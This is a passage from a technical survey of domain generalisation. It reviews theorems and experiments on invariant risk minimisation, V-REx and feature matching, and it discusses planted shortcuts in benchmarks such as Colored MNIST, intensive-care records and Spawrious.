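$$z_c\sim\mathcal N(y\,\mu_c,\ \sigma_c^2 I),\qquad z_s\sim\mathcal N(y\,\mu_e,\ \sigma_e^2 I),\qquad x=f(z_c,z_s).$$

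The invariant features $z_c$ have the same mean and variance in every domain, while the mean $\mu_e$ and variance $\sigma_e^2$ of the $d_s$ shortcut features $z_s$ depend on the domain $e$. The function $f$ turns both groups of features into the image without losing information. The learner has unlimited data from each of $T$ domains.

When $f$ and the representation are linear, the result depends on whether $T$ exceeds $d_s$. If $T>d_s$, then barring exact coincidences between domains, every non-trivial solution that satisfies the IRM condition ignores the shortcuts. If $T\le d_s$ and the shortcut means are linearly independent, some representation satisfies the condition, uses shortcuts, and has a lower training loss than the best invariant predictor, so it scores better on the IRM objective.

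A case with two hospitals and two shortcuts shows how this happens. Tint and sharpness each have independent noise of variance 1. At hospital A, tumour patches average 1.5 for tint and 0.5 for sharpness, and healthy patches average −1.5 and −0.5. At hospital B, the two features swap values. Tint alone needs a different classifier at each hospital, and so does sharpness. But their sum has a mean of 2 for tumours and −2 for healthy patches at both hospitals, with a variance of 2, so the same classifier on the sum is best at both. This classifier satisfies IRM's constraint, and it incurs no V-REx penalty because its losses at the two hospitals are equal. It is right 92 per cent of the time at A and B, but only 8 per cent of the time at a hospital where the averages of both features change sign.

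Adding a third hospital where tumours average 1.5 on both features would show that the sum is not invariant, because it averages 3 there. Each new domain removes one such misleading direction, so $d_s+1-T$ remain with $d_s$ shortcut features and $T$ domains. With 100 shortcut features and four hospitals, 97 remain.

The damage can be large. Rosenfeld and colleagues also prove that a predictor built only from shortcuts can satisfy the IRM condition and make fewer training errors than the best invariant predictor, if the combined shortcut separates the classes better than the invariant features do. In the example, the sum would make fewer training errors than a shape feature that is right 75 per cent of the time.

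Arjovsky and colleagues had earlier shown that roughly $d-r+d/r$ domains are sufficient in the linear case, for $d$ input dimensions and a representation of rank $r$. A colour patch 96 pixels square has 27,648 input values, so with $r=100$ and each hospital as a domain, the formula gives about 27,800 hospitals. The newer threshold is much lower because it counts only shortcut features, but Rosenfeld and colleagues still expect complex data to have far more shortcut features than training domains.

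### A predictor that is invariant only in training

When the representation is non-linear, adding training domains no longer removes shortcuts one direction at a time. Rosenfeld and colleagues show this by constructing a predictor that looks invariant on nearly all the training data but behaves like empirical risk minimisation (ERM) on other data.

In an example with 100 shortcut features of unit variance and four training hospitals, the images form eight clouds in the space of shortcut features, one for tumour and one for healthy tissue at each hospital. A typical image lies about 10 units from the centre of its cloud. A ball of radius 14.1 surrounds each centre. Inside the balls, $\Phi$ outputs only the invariant features and sets the shortcut entries to zero. Outside them, it outputs both groups. The ERM classifier takes the output of $\Phi$ as its input and keeps its usual weights for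 shape, tint and all other features.

Inside the balls the shortcut weights have nothing to act on, so the predictions match those of the best invariant predictor. The share of training images outside is at most

$$p=\exp\!\Big(-\frac{d_s\,\min(\epsilon-1,(\epsilon-1)^2)}{8}\Big),$$

where the radius is $\sqrt{\epsilon\,d_s}$. Here $\epsilon=2$, which gives fewer than four images in a million. The gradient penalty shrinks with $p^2$, so it is close to zero. On the few images outside the balls, the predictor follows ERM and often gains a little training accuracy, which can make it more attractive than the truly invariant solution. Telling the two apart from data would take a number of samples exponential in $d_s$.

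At a new hospital whose centres lie at least 18 units from all eight training centres, more than 99.9 per cent of images fall outside the balls, where the predictor is identical to the ERM classifier. If the shortcuts also reverse strongly enough at the new hospital, and the ERM classifier relied on shortcuts that worked at every training hospital, the predictor's error exceeds 97 per cent, by the theorem. Similar constructions show that V-REx and several related objectives can fail in the same way.

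The theorem shows that such a predictor exists, but not that gradient descent finds it. A network would have to learn an odd rule that switches at the edge of the training data. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, object that the example depends on training domains that barely overlap, which lets the representation memorise them. Rosenfeld and colleagues concede that the failure would not occur if the training domains covered the whole space of shortcuts, but they expect ERM to do just as well in that case.

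### IRMv1 accepts predictors that IRM rejects

Kamath and colleagues found a failure that can occur even with few dimensions and domains that are close together. They reduce the coloured digits to two bits, shape and colour, and assume unlimited data. In one case, shape is wrong 10 per cent of the time in every domain. Colour is wrong 20 and 25 per cent of the time in the two training domains, so shape is now the better signal in both. In the unseen domain, colour is wrong 90 per cent of the time. The table gives half the mean squared error, which is 0.50 for a constant guess of zero.

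| Domain | ERM | Exact IRM | IRMv1 with an unlimited penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training, colour wrong 20% | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| Training, colour wrong 25% | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| Unseen, colour wrong 90% | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.38 |

Exact IRM finds the shape predictor. IRMv1 relies on colour more than ERM does, and its reliance grows as the penalty weight $\lambda$ rises.

The cause lies in the dummy classifier, which checks only whether rescaling the output would help. For the squared loss, the gradient is zero when $\mathbb E[f^2]=\mathbb E[Yf]$. Suppose the prediction takes the sign of shape, with size $u$ when colour agrees with shape and $v$ when it disagrees. Both sides of the equation are then linear in the error rate of colour. An equation of this kind that holds in two domains holds in all of them, so a third domain adds no constraint. If $\alpha$ is the error rate of shape, the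 solutions satisfy either

$$u=v\qquad\text{or}\qquad u+v=\frac{1}{1-2\alpha}.$$

The case $u=v$ gives two predictors, the shape predictor and the constant zero. With $\alpha=0.1$, the other case gives two more, one with $u=0.956$ and $v=0.294$ and one with these values swapped. Both of these use colour, but no rescaling improves either of them in any domain, and the first has the lowest training loss of the four.

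These extra solutions exist only when $\alpha(1-\alpha)\le 1/8$, which means shape is wrong at most about 14.6 per cent of the time. In the original task shape is wrong 25 per cent of the time, so they do not arise. Kamath and colleagues find a similar failure for the log loss when shape is wrong 5 per cent of the time and colour is wrong 10 and 20 per cent of the time. A more reliable invariant feature can therefore make IRMv1 worse than ERM.

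### When the right invariances are not enough

Exact IRM can fail too. Kamath and colleagues construct a family of domains with two measurements. Each predicts the label in the same way in every domain, but the two cannot be combined into one invariant predictor. The first measurement always has a loss of 0.47. The second has a loss of $0.47+0.09\,\theta$, where $\theta$ varies between domains from $-1/6$ to $1/3$. As $\theta$ approaches $1/3$, the second measurement is almost always zero, so it carries almost no information. If every training domain has a negative $\theta$, IRM selects the second measurement, whose loss in the worst domain approaches 0.50. Toyota and Fukumizu avoid this problem because only the relation between $X_1$ and the label stays fixed in their set of domains.

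Whether an invariance extends beyond the training domains also depends on how domains vary. Let a parameter $\theta$ index the domains. If the distribution changes only continuously with $\theta$, even a whole interval of training domains may tell us nothing about the rest, because the distribution can start to change differently just outside the interval. If the distribution is an analytic function of $\theta$, its values on any interval determine it everywhere. Under this analytic assumption, and for inputs and labels with finitely many values, Kamath and colleagues prove that almost any two distinct domains are enough to identify every invariance in the sense of exact IRM. For the condition behind IRMv1, their proof requires uncountably many domains.

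Two domains can be enough here, far fewer than the threshold of Rosenfeld and colleagues, because the set of possible inputs is finite. There are then only finitely many ways to group the inputs into a representation, and a wrong grouping is unlikely to appear invariant across both domains by chance. But if the features are continuous, a model can tune a combination such as tint plus sharpness until it appears invariant across the domains.

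### Why equal feature distributions do not guarantee transfer

Theorems about feature matching, the approach of CORAL, MMD and DANN, lead to a more basic difficulty. Vuong, Vo and colleagues (2025), in *Why Domain Generalization Fail?*, state a bound from earlier work that holds for any two domains $e$ and $e'$:

$$D\big(P^e_Y,P^{e'}_Y\big)\ \le\ D\big(P^e_\Phi,P^{e'}_\Phi\big)+R^e(f)+R^{e'}(f).$$

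The left side is the distance between the label proportions. The right side contains the distance between the feature distributions and the loss terms for the two domains. If the tumour shares differ and a penalty drives the feature distance to zero, the loss terms must be at least as large as the distance between the label proportions. This is the general form of the 40-point minimum error for hospitals with tumour shares of 50 and 90 per cent. The same inequality applies to an unseen hospital, so a representation with the same distribution everywhere cannot be accurate at both a cancer centre and a screening clinic.

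Equal label proportions remove that obstacle, but an invariant representation can still fail in an unseen domain. In the coloured digits, the distances between label proportions and between colour distributions are both zero, so the bound allows perfect accuracy. A rule based on colour still fails in the unseen domain because the relation between colour and label has changed. Kamath and colleagues consider a stronger requirement, that the joint distribution of label and features stay the same. This would rule out colour here and favour the better measurement in their $\theta$ example, but no representation can meet it when tumour shares differ between hospitals.

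### Necessary and sufficient conditions

Vuong and colleagues ask what any method must preserve if it is to generalise. They look for a predictor that is optimal in every domain at once, and assume unlimited data, a causal feature that determines the probabilities of the labels, and training domains that cover all its values. Two conditions are then necessary:

- The predictor is optimal in every training domain.
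- The representation keeps all the information that the image holds about the invariant feature, whether or not it keeps other information as well.

The theorem states that some classifier built on a representation works everywhere if and only if the representation meets the information condition.

A predictor that is optimal in every training domain will generalise to unseen domains if it also meets any one of three conditions. These are that its representation is exactly invariant, that the training domains cover all combinations of causal and shortcut features, or that the predictor stays optimal under every change to the images that leaves the causal feature unchanged. A developer with only a few domains cannot verify any of these conditions.

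Vuong and colleagues argue that many methods pursue a sufficient condition for generalisation but violate a necessary one in doing so. Feature matching raises the loss in the training domains when label proportions differ between them, and V-REx raises it when some domains are harder than others. Compressing the representation can discard the causal feature. They find no such conflict in exact IRM, but also no significant advantage over ERM when there are few training domains.

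The theory assumes that once the causal feature is known, the rest of the image adds nothing to the prediction, which excludes the shortcuts that cause the most trouble. The coloured digits violate this assumption because colour improves the prediction even when the shape is known. The shape predictor is therefore not optimal in either training domain, and by the theory's definition no predictor that generalises exists. The theory explains how a penalty can discard useful information, but it offers little insight into shortcuts that help in every training domain.

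### When ERM fails, and when its shortcut helps

Li (2026), in *Separating Shortcut Transition from Cross-Family OOD Failure in a Minimal Model*, studies exactly that kind of shortcut. The model has one invariant bit and one shortcut bit, each correct with some probability, and their errors are independent given the label. Let $\rho_{\text{inv}}$ be the correlation of the invariant bit with the label, $\rho_{\text{train}}$ the average correlation of the shortcut in training, and $\rho_{\text{test}}$ its correlation in the unseen domain. With unlimited data, ERM with logistic loss and a small penalty on large weights follows the shortcut whenever $\rho_{\text{train}}>\rho_{\text{inv}}$. Its error in the unseen domain then exceeds that of the invariant rule by

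$$\frac{\rho_{\text{inv}}-\rho_{\text{test}}}{2}.$$

Li tests a case with $\rho_{\text{inv}}=0.55$ and $\rho_{\text{train}}=0.80$. If $\rho_{\text{test}}$ is −0.30, the shortcut rule's error under the formula is 65 per cent, compared with 22.5 per cent for the invariant rule. If $\rho_{\text{test}}$ is 0.70, the same trained model's error is 15 per cent, lower than the invariant rule's. So a model that has learned a shortcut is a poor choice only if the shortcut weakens enough, and we can't tell from the training data whether it will. When the invariant bit is perfect, Li proves that ERM still gives the shortcut some weight but never enough to cause an error, even where the shortcut reverses.

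The model shows why ERM can do better or worse than another method trained on the same data, depending on the unseen domain, but it proves nothing about invariance objectives.

### How many domains suffice

Dwork, Hu and Shao (2025), in *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?*, make no causal assumptions. They draw the training and unseen domains at random from the same population, and assume only that some classifier in the class under consideration has a reasonably low error in every domain. They aim for an error of at most $\tau$, say 30 per cent, in nearly all domains.

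Their measure of difficulty is the domain shattering dimension. A class of classifiers shatters a set of domains with margin $\alpha$ if, for every way of splitting the set in two, some classifier in the class has an error below $\tau-\alpha$ on every domain in one part and above $\tau$ on every domain in the other. To shatter three hospitals, the class needs a suitable classifier for each of the eight possible splits. The dimension $G$ is the size of the largest set the class can shatter. If $G$ is large, good results at many hospitals may imply nothing about results at the next one.

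After training on $T$ domains, the share of the population in which the learned classifier has an error above $\tau$ is, with probability at least $1-\delta$, at most

$$O\!\left(\frac{G\log^2 T+\log(1/\delta)}{T}\right).$$

A lower bound for a slightly enlarged family of domains matches this up to the squared logarithm. With $G=5$ and a tolerated failure rate of one hospital in ten, training requires about 50 hospitals, ignoring constants and logarithms. When all domains are similar enough, $G$ is 1.

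Dwork and colleagues also relate $G$ to the VC dimension $d_{\mathrm{VC}}$, the largest number of examples that a class of classifiers can label in every possible way. $G$ is at most of order $d_{\mathrm{VC}}\log(1/\alpha)$, and some families reach that limit. Any class that is learnable from one domain is therefore learnable across domains in this sense. For a large neural network, the limit is too high to be useful, although $G$ itself may be far smaller.

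The method behind the upper bound minimises the error in the worst training domain, which pooled ERM can fail to do. Suppose one classifier has an error of 30 per cent in every domain, and another has no error in half the domains and an error of 50 per cent in the rest. Pooled ERM picks the second, because its average error is only 25 per cent. Minimising the worst error picks the first, and so would V-REx with a penalty weight above 0.8. The theorem supports worst-case training and does not involve invariance. Its guarantee does not apply to the coloured digits, because their unseen domain does not come from the same population as the training domains.

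### Domains chosen by an adversary

Dwork, Ghasemi and Hu (2026), in *Rural Readiness*, also drop the assumption of a common population. An adversary chooses the $T$ training domains and the unseen one. Some classifier must have an error of at most $a$ in every training domain, but those domains need not be related to the unseen one. Because no method can guarantee a low error in the unseen domain under these conditions, they set a relative goal. The learned model must do nearly as well in any unseen domain as the worst classifier with an error of at most $b$ in every training domain, where $b$ is somewhat larger than $a$.

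In the worst case, the total number of labelled training examples this takes is, up to logarithmic factors,

$$\frac{b}{(b-a)^2}\;T\,\big(d_{\mathrm{VC}}+\log(1/\delta)\big).$$

The lower bound comes from a search problem. There are many classifiers, each of which reads one bit of the input. In each training domain, a different group of them is slightly too inaccurate, and exactly one classifier is accurate enough in all the training domains. In the unseen domain, that classifier is always right and the others are no better than guessing. To find it, a learner must examine every training domain closely enough to rule out that domain's group.

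The number of examples needed falls sharply if the comparison also admits classifiers that fail in a small share $\gamma$ of the training domains, because the factor $T$ becomes $1/\gamma$. With $a=0.1$, $b=0.2$, $d_{\mathrm{VC}}=50$ and 100 hospitals, the strict version needs about 100,000 examples and the relaxed version with $\gamma=0.1$ needs about 10,000, ignoring constants and logarithms.

The guarantee can be too weak to be useful. In the coloured digits, any threshold $b$ that the shape model meets with its 25 per cent error is also met by the colour model, whose errors in the two training domains are 10 and 20 per cent. The guarantee then allows an error of 90 per cent in the unseen domain. Preferring the shape model requires an assumption beyond low error in every training domain, such as that relations which stay stable in training will stay stable elsewhere.

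### Limited data and limited computation

Most of these theorems assume unlimited data from each domain, and invariance that holds exactly across the domains will generally not hold exactly in finite samples from them. Kamath and colleagues shifted the error rates of shape and colour in three training domains by at most half a percentage point, which sampling could do by chance. The only predictor that then satisfied IRMv1's condition exactly was the constant zero. A finite penalty weight allows for such noise, but the weight must grow at a suitable rate as the amount of data increases.

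Related work selects, from a list of measured variables, those that predict the label in the same way in every domain. According to *What Environment Invariance Identifies* (2026), a finite-sample theory of this task must show that non-invariant sets of variables violate invariance by some margin, and that the estimation error is small enough to detect that margin. In a simulation with eight variables and 1,000 samples, the theory's predictions held every time, including that the test accepts sets containing the direct causes of the label plus other variables. According to *Bayesian Invariance Modeling of Multi-Environment Data* (2025), more sets tend to look invariant when there are fewer domains. More data per domain leads to the right set only if the available domains are enough to identify it.

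Computation is another limit. *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization* (2025) observes that existing general methods search through all subsets of variables, explicitly or implicitly. Thirty variables have more than a billion subsets. The paper concludes that learning causal relations from data is fundamentally harder than detecting associations, and proposes a relaxed method that gives up some statistical accuracy for speed.

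Two results on ERM with small samples have flawed proofs. *How Many Samples Are Enough for Learning Across Domains?* (Zheng, 2026) derives the requirement $N\ge A/T+B$, where $N$ is the number of examples per domain and $T$ is the number of domains. The requirement falls as domains are added, but never below $B$. The proof assumes that one pooled model fits the training domains at least as well as separate models fitted to each, when in fact the separate models fit at least as well as the pooled one. For example, if a blue tint always means tumour at one hospital and healthy tissue at another, separate models make no errors, while a single model based on tint is wrong half the time. The formula is therefore plausible only where one classifier is close to the best in every domain. *Can Domain Generalization be Guaranteed in Small-Sample Learning?* (Zheng, 2026) bounds the loss of regularised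 ERM in unseen domains, but one step of the proof rescales the margin of error without justification. The bound also includes the distance between the training and unseen distributions, which a developer cannot measure in advance.

### Which assumptions a developer can check

Some assumptions can be checked with only the training data. A developer can compare the share of tumour patches at each hospital, and a large difference is a warning against matching feature distributions. The developer can also easily test whether one model has an acceptable error at every training hospital, which is all that *Rural Readiness* assumes. If the developer suspects a shortcut that can be measured, such as stain tint, comparing how strongly stain tint and cell shape correlate with the label shows whether ERM is likely to rely on the shortcut. Having two pathologists label the same patches can show whether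 the label is as uncertain as Toyota and Fukumizu's classification theorem requires.

Evidence can count against other assumptions but cannot confirm them. If a relation that looked invariant at hospitals A, B and C breaks at D, the first three had not exposed every shortcut. Even if the relation holds at D, it may still break at E. Similarly, the way the hospitals joined the project can cast doubt on the assumption that all hospitals come from one population, since those that share data are often large and well equipped. But no statistic from their images can confirm that a rural clinic belongs to the same population.

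The linear threshold depends on the number of shortcut features, which a developer cannot observe in an image model. The developer also cannot tell whether the training hospitals cover all combinations of causal and shortcut features, because nobody has a list of either. The relation between shortcut and label at the unseen hospital cannot be measured during training because, by definition, the training data includes nothing from that hospital.

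A few labelled images from hospital E would help address that last point, but using them would turn the problem from generalisation into adaptation. Theoretical results differ on how much they would help. *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (2026) finds that, in linear models with partly known causal structure, some target data makes invariance methods less dependent on their strict assumptions. In the adversarial setting of *Rural Readiness*, which has no such structure, a labelled target sample does not reduce the number of training examples needed in the worst case until it is almost large enough to train a model on hospital E alone.

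## Experiments with a shortcut planted in the data

Whether an invariance penalty helps depends on how the shortcut relates to the label in the unseen domain, which a developer cannot measure during training. Researchers can control this relationship by planting the shortcut themselves. They then know which feature a model should ignore, how well it predicts the label in each training domain and how far that relationship reverses in the test domain. If a method beats ERM on such data, its mechanism can work. But because the researchers chose the size of the reversal, the result doesn't show how often a new hospital or camera produces a similar one. In all the experiments below, every training domain is available at once.

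### Colored MNIST and the choice of settings

Arjovsky and colleagues trained small, fully connected networks on the two Colored MNIST domains in which colour agrees with the label 90 and 80 per cent of the time, and tested them on one where it agrees 10 per cent of the time. Over ten runs, ERM averaged 87.4 per cent accuracy in the training domains and 17.1 per cent in the unseen one. IRM averaged 70.8 and 66.9 per cent. A network trained with ERM on greyscale copies of the images, so that it could not use colour, reached 73.5 and 73.0 per cent, close to the ceiling of 75. In the unseen domain, IRM therefore closed about nine-tenths of the gap between ERM and the greyscale network, but its accuracy in the training domains was 17 points lower than ERM's.

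The IRM network still used colour to some extent. *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (2025) estimates the highest error rate a Colored MNIST model could have if the link between colour and label changed. The estimate is about 95 per cent for ERM, 65 per cent for IRM and 25 per cent for a greyscale model, so in the worst case IRM would still do worse than guessing.

The larger problem is that the settings for Colored MNIST were chosen using the test domain, according to Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues (2021) in *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings*. When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz repeated the comparison without using the test domain to choose settings, IRM's advantage disappeared. Part of the advantage returned when Salaudeen and Koyejo (2022), in *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General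 Representations*, chose settings using labelled images from the unseen domain.

| Data used to choose the settings | Experiment | ERM, unseen domain | IRM, unseen domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images set aside from the training domains | Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz | 10.0% | 10.1% |
| Each training domain held out in turn | Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Labelled images from the unseen domain | Salaudeen and Koyejo | 26.5% | 51.0% |

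Both procedures that don't use the unseen domain favour models that follow colour, because colour predicts the class correctly more often than shape does in each training domain. A search over penalty weights may well produce a model that follows shape, but these procedures reject it. Even the 51.0 per cent in the last row is no better than chance, since the two classes are about equally common.

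Salaudeen and Koyejo's method, TCRI, is also meant to solve the selection problem. It learns one representation that should hold in every domain and another for whatever is specific to each domain, and penalises any dependence between the two within a class. They then choose the trained model with the least such dependence, measured on validation images from the training domains, rather than the most accurate one. With this rule, one version of TCRI scored 53.0 per cent in the reversed domain, while ERM, IRM and V-REx all scored 10 per cent. It scored 54.7 and 60.1 per cent when the other two domains were hidden in turn, against 71.8 and 72.8 per cent for ERM. Salaudeen and Koyejo take its similar accuracy across domains as evidence that it uses only general information. But a model that mostly guessed would also have similar, low accuracy everywhere, so TCRI seems to have avoided colour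 without learning much about shape.

### A shortcut of varying strength in hospital records

Zhang and colleagues planted shortcuts in the records of 30,680 intensive-care patients in the United States. The task was to predict from the first 48 hours whether a patient would die in hospital. Three regions supplied the training data, and a fourth, the South, was the unseen domain. The researchers added a copy of the label, with some errors, to each record to mimic a hospital code that happened to correlate with death. The copy was wrong 90 per cent of the time in the South. Its average error rate in training was 10, 30 or 50 per cent, with the three regions' rates spaced ten points apart.

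They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random patient who survived. Random guessing scores 0.5. The table shows the results when they chose settings using the training regions.

| Average error of the planted copy in training | ERM | IRM | Best of seven alternatives to ERM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.305 | 0.347 | 0.400 |
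| 30% | 0.694 | 0.704 | 0.726 |
| 50% | 0.865 | 0.862 | 0.872 |

ERM without the planted copy scored 0.879. The alternatives clearly outperformed ERM only when the shortcut was extreme, and even the best of them then ranked patients worse than chance. At 50 per cent, the copy carries almost no information on average, so plain ERM does not rely on it.

Selecting the model on a separate validation domain, where the copy was right exactly half the time, made more difference than any of the seven methods. For the strongest shortcut, it raised the scores of ERM from 0.305 to 0.678 and IRM from 0.347 to 0.733. This remedy requires labelled data from a domain where the shortcut already fails.

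Zhang and colleagues also created a shortcut by leaving records out. They removed patients from the Midwest data until deaths made up 80 per cent of the men's records and 5 per cent of the women's. In the South, the figures were 10 and 50 per cent. A model that infers a patient's sex can exploit this in training and will fail in the South. None of the methods significantly improved on ERM overall, and the few that treated the sexes more equally were much less accurate.

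On the unaltered intensive-care records, a model trained on the other regions scored 0.879 in the South and one trained on the South itself scored 0.852, so there was no drop in performance for invariance to correct. Raising the penalty weight only lowered performance. The unaltered chest X-rays showed a real shift. Zhang and colleagues trained on two American collections, kept a third for validation and tested on PadChest, the only one from outside the United States. For eight diagnoses together, ERM scored 0.862, against 0.894 for a model trained on PadChest. IRM scored 0.857, CORAL 0.855 and V-REx 0.846, so none of them narrowed the gap. For pneumonia alone, CORAL did better than ERM, at 0.756 against 0.718, but ERM's score had a standard deviation of 0.053 over five repeats.

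### Which domains the model trains on

ERM fails on Colored MNIST only when the reversed domain is held out. When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz held out the 90 per cent domain instead, ERM scored 72.7 per cent. It had trained on the domains where colour agrees with the label 80 and 10 per cent of the time. In the pooled training data, colour agrees with the label 45 per cent of the time, so it is almost useless for prediction and ERM learns shape.

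Salaudeen and Koyejo varied the training domains by adding a third, in which colour agrees with the label either 70 or 20 per cent of the time. They tested on an unseen domain where it agrees 10 per cent of the time, and in all three cases they used labelled data from that domain to choose settings. GroupDRO, in the table, minimises the loss on the training domain where it is highest.

| Agreement of colour and label in training | ERM | IRM | V-REx | GroupDRO |
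|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 80% | 26.5% | 51.0% | 49.7% | 26.0% |
| 90%, 80% and 70% | 16.3% | 43.8% | 19.5% | 36.4% |
| 90%, 80% and 20% | 52.6% | 51.7% | 59.4% | 71.4% |

Adding a third domain with the same kind of shortcut did not help ERM, IRM or V-REx. Adding one with the reversed shortcut doubled ERM's accuracy and brought GroupDRO close to the ceiling, because a model that follows colour is now wrong 80 per cent of the time in one training domain. It did not help IRM. In this case, one well-chosen domain helped more than an invariance penalty. ERM still scored below the 75 per cent that the best classifier for the pooled data would reach by following shape, since colour predicts the label correctly only 63 per cent of the time across the three domains.

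The same paper plants a shortcut in PACS, a collection of pictures in several styles. In one domain, urban subjects such as dogs and houses are cartoons and the rest, such as elephants, are paintings. A second domain swaps the styles, and a third consists of photographs. When one of the mixed domains was hidden during training, ERM scored 31.2 per cent, IRM 30.3 per cent and a version of TCRI 62.8 per cent. But this version scored 65.0 per cent on the photographs, where ERM reached 97.6 per cent. IRM also scored 62.8 per cent on the hidden mixed domain when tuned on it, with the same spread between runs. This suggests that IRM and this version of TCRI may both have given every picture in that domain the more common label.

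The penalty can also fail because of how researchers divide the data into domains. *Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift* (2020) used digits with two colours for each label and divided them in two ways: into four domains, each with a fixed colour for each label, and into two domains that mixed the colours in ratios of 60:40 and 40:60. IRM did no better than ERM with either division, while a greyscale model worked perfectly. If the labels shared no colours, colour identified the label equally well in every training domain, so IRM had no instability to detect.

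A subtler failure occurs when the shortcut reveals the domain. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Out-of-distribution Prediction with Invariant Risk Minimization*, built a version of the coloured digits in which 90 per cent of images in one training domain belong to class 1, but only 10 per cent in the other. Images of class 1 are mostly green in the first domain and mostly blue in the second, while images of class 0 are mostly red in both. A network can use the colours to work out the domain, and knowing the domain is enough to guess the class correctly 90 per cent of the time. A representation that records only the domain never takes the same value in both domains, so IRM has no average labels to compare between them and its condition holds.

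Guo and colleagues found that IRM's accuracy in the unseen domain fell sharply once the main colour for each class and domain appeared more than 75 per cent of the time, which is how often shape predicts the label correctly. Adding a penalty that matches the features of each class between domains helped, but balancing the classes within each domain did not. The problem does not appear in the original Colored MNIST because its two training domains look too similar for a network to tell apart. A network can often tell hospitals apart, though, and a stain that identifies a cancer centre also identifies a place where tumours are common.

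The results also depend on which feature is invariant. Kamath and colleagues trained networks on versions of Colored MNIST in which colour, rather than the digit, was the reliable feature. The failure they had predicted for IRMv1 was easier to see in these versions than in the usual one.

### Similar domains and large networks

Yoshida and Slavakis (2025), in *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation*, explain why the IRMv1 penalty can weaken in a large network. They prove that

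$$\sum_{e}R^e(w\cdot\Phi)\le\delta\quad\Longrightarrow\quad\big|\nabla_w R^e(w\cdot\Phi)\big|^2\le 2L_\Phi\,\delta\quad\text{for every training domain } e,$$

where $L_\Phi$ limits how quickly the gradient changes as $w$ changes. The reason is that a loss cannot fall below zero. If it is already near zero and its slope changes slowly, the slope must be small. A model that fits the training data closely therefore has a small penalty, whether it uses shape, colour or memorised images. Similar domains make this easier, because the same shortcut gives a low loss in all of them, and so does a network with more weights than the task needs.

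Arjovsky and colleagues had expected high-capacity models to have a better chance of learning invariance. Capacity can both help and hurt, because a model needs enough of it to represent the invariant relation, but more can let the model satisfy the penalty without finding that relation.

To measure the effect of similarity between domains, Yoshida and Slavakis simulated data with a numerical label, five invariant features and five shortcuts. The domains differed in their noise level, which they kept at 0.2 in one training domain and lowered from 2 to 1 and then 0.6 in the other. The mean squared error of IRMv1's weights on the invariant features rose from 0.49 to 0.80 and then 1.42. The correct weights are all 1, so a model that gave these features zero weight would have an error of 1.

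Their remedy changes the penalty in two ways. It squares the gradient of each example before averaging, and it then gives extra weight to the domain with the largest result:

$$J_e=\mathbb E_e\big[|\nabla_w\ell|^2\big],\qquad (1-\alpha T)\max_e J_e+\alpha\sum_e J_e .$$

Here $T$ is the number of training domains. With two domains and $\alpha=-1$, the penalty is twice the larger value minus the smaller one, which imitates a domain more extreme than either. For the colour model described earlier, the two values are about 0.28 and 0.49, so the penalty is 0.70, while the shape model's is 0.23. IRMv1's penalties for the two models differ by less than 0.01 per domain. However, with noisy labels even the shape model has a nonzero penalty. A model that outputs zero has none, so setting the penalty weight too high favours that model.

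In the simulation, this version cut the error on the invariant features from 0.80 to 0.22 for the middle pair of domains. For the most similar pair the error was still 1.01, so the method could not compensate for domains that barely differ. A second version, which adds the variance of $J_e$ between domains, worked better on images. With ResNet-18, a standard image network far larger than the task requires, it scored 68.1 per cent on Colored MNIST, against 64.7 per cent for IRMv1 and 30.9 per cent for ERM. The large network therefore made the original penalty less effective, but the penalty still helped. On the ordinary versions of the image collections PACS and VLCS, which have no planted shortcut, both penalties scored within 1.2 points of ERM.

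Greater diversity helps ordinary training too. In another experiment with intensive-care records, Zhang and colleagues added label-related noise to each patient's admission weight. When they doubled the difference in the noise's strength between training regions, ERM's score rose from 0.388 to 0.556 and IRM's from 0.386 to 0.557. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) reports a similar pattern in simulated data. As its measure of diversity rose from 0 to 0.8, accuracy in the worst group of examples rose from 54 to 76 per cent for ERM and from 61 to 84 per cent for IRM. The paper concludes that IRM benefits more, but IRM's lead grew only from seven points to eight.

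### Realistic images and text

For a more realistic test than coloured digits, Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues (2023), in *Spawrious*, used an image generator to make 152,064 realistic pictures of four dog breeds against six backgrounds. In three of the six versions of the task, each breed has its own background in 97 per cent of its pictures in one training domain and 87 per cent in the other. The remaining pictures show a background common to all four breeds. In the test, each breed appears only against a background it never had in training, usually one that belonged to another breed. The other three versions link pairs of breeds to pairs of backgrounds in training, then swap the pairs in the test. Lynch and colleagues chose all settings on the training domains, so these results avoid the main flaw of the original Colored MNIST experiment. The table shows average accuracy in the unseen domain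 over the six versions.

| Network | ERM | IRM | CORAL | MMD with an autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 63.1% | 60.6% | 70.8% | 71.9% |
| ResNet-50 | 70.2% | 71.9% | 77.5% | 70.2% |

All methods scored 98 to 99 per cent on new pictures from the training domains, so accuracy there did not reveal these differences. IRM was slightly worse than ERM with the smaller network and slightly better with the larger one. CORAL gained more than seven points with both, although it cannot detect the colour shortcut in Colored MNIST. This is probably because some backgrounds in four of the six versions are more frequent in one training domain than in the other. CORAL can remove this kind of difference, which Colored MNIST lacks. The larger network alone raised ERM's score by seven points, about as much as CORAL did, and eliminated MMD's advantage.

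The most recent test, on text, is much more favourable to IRM. Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, planted shortcuts in book reviews, news articles and film plots. They inserted words that depended on the label, let a hidden factor influence both the label and the inserted words, or kept mainly texts in which a chosen feature agreed with the label. The shortcut varied in strength between two training domains and reversed completely in the test. IRM beat ERM on this test in all nine combinations of dataset and shortcut, by 6.9 to 58.1 points, but scored 2.2 to 11.7 points lower on data like the training data.

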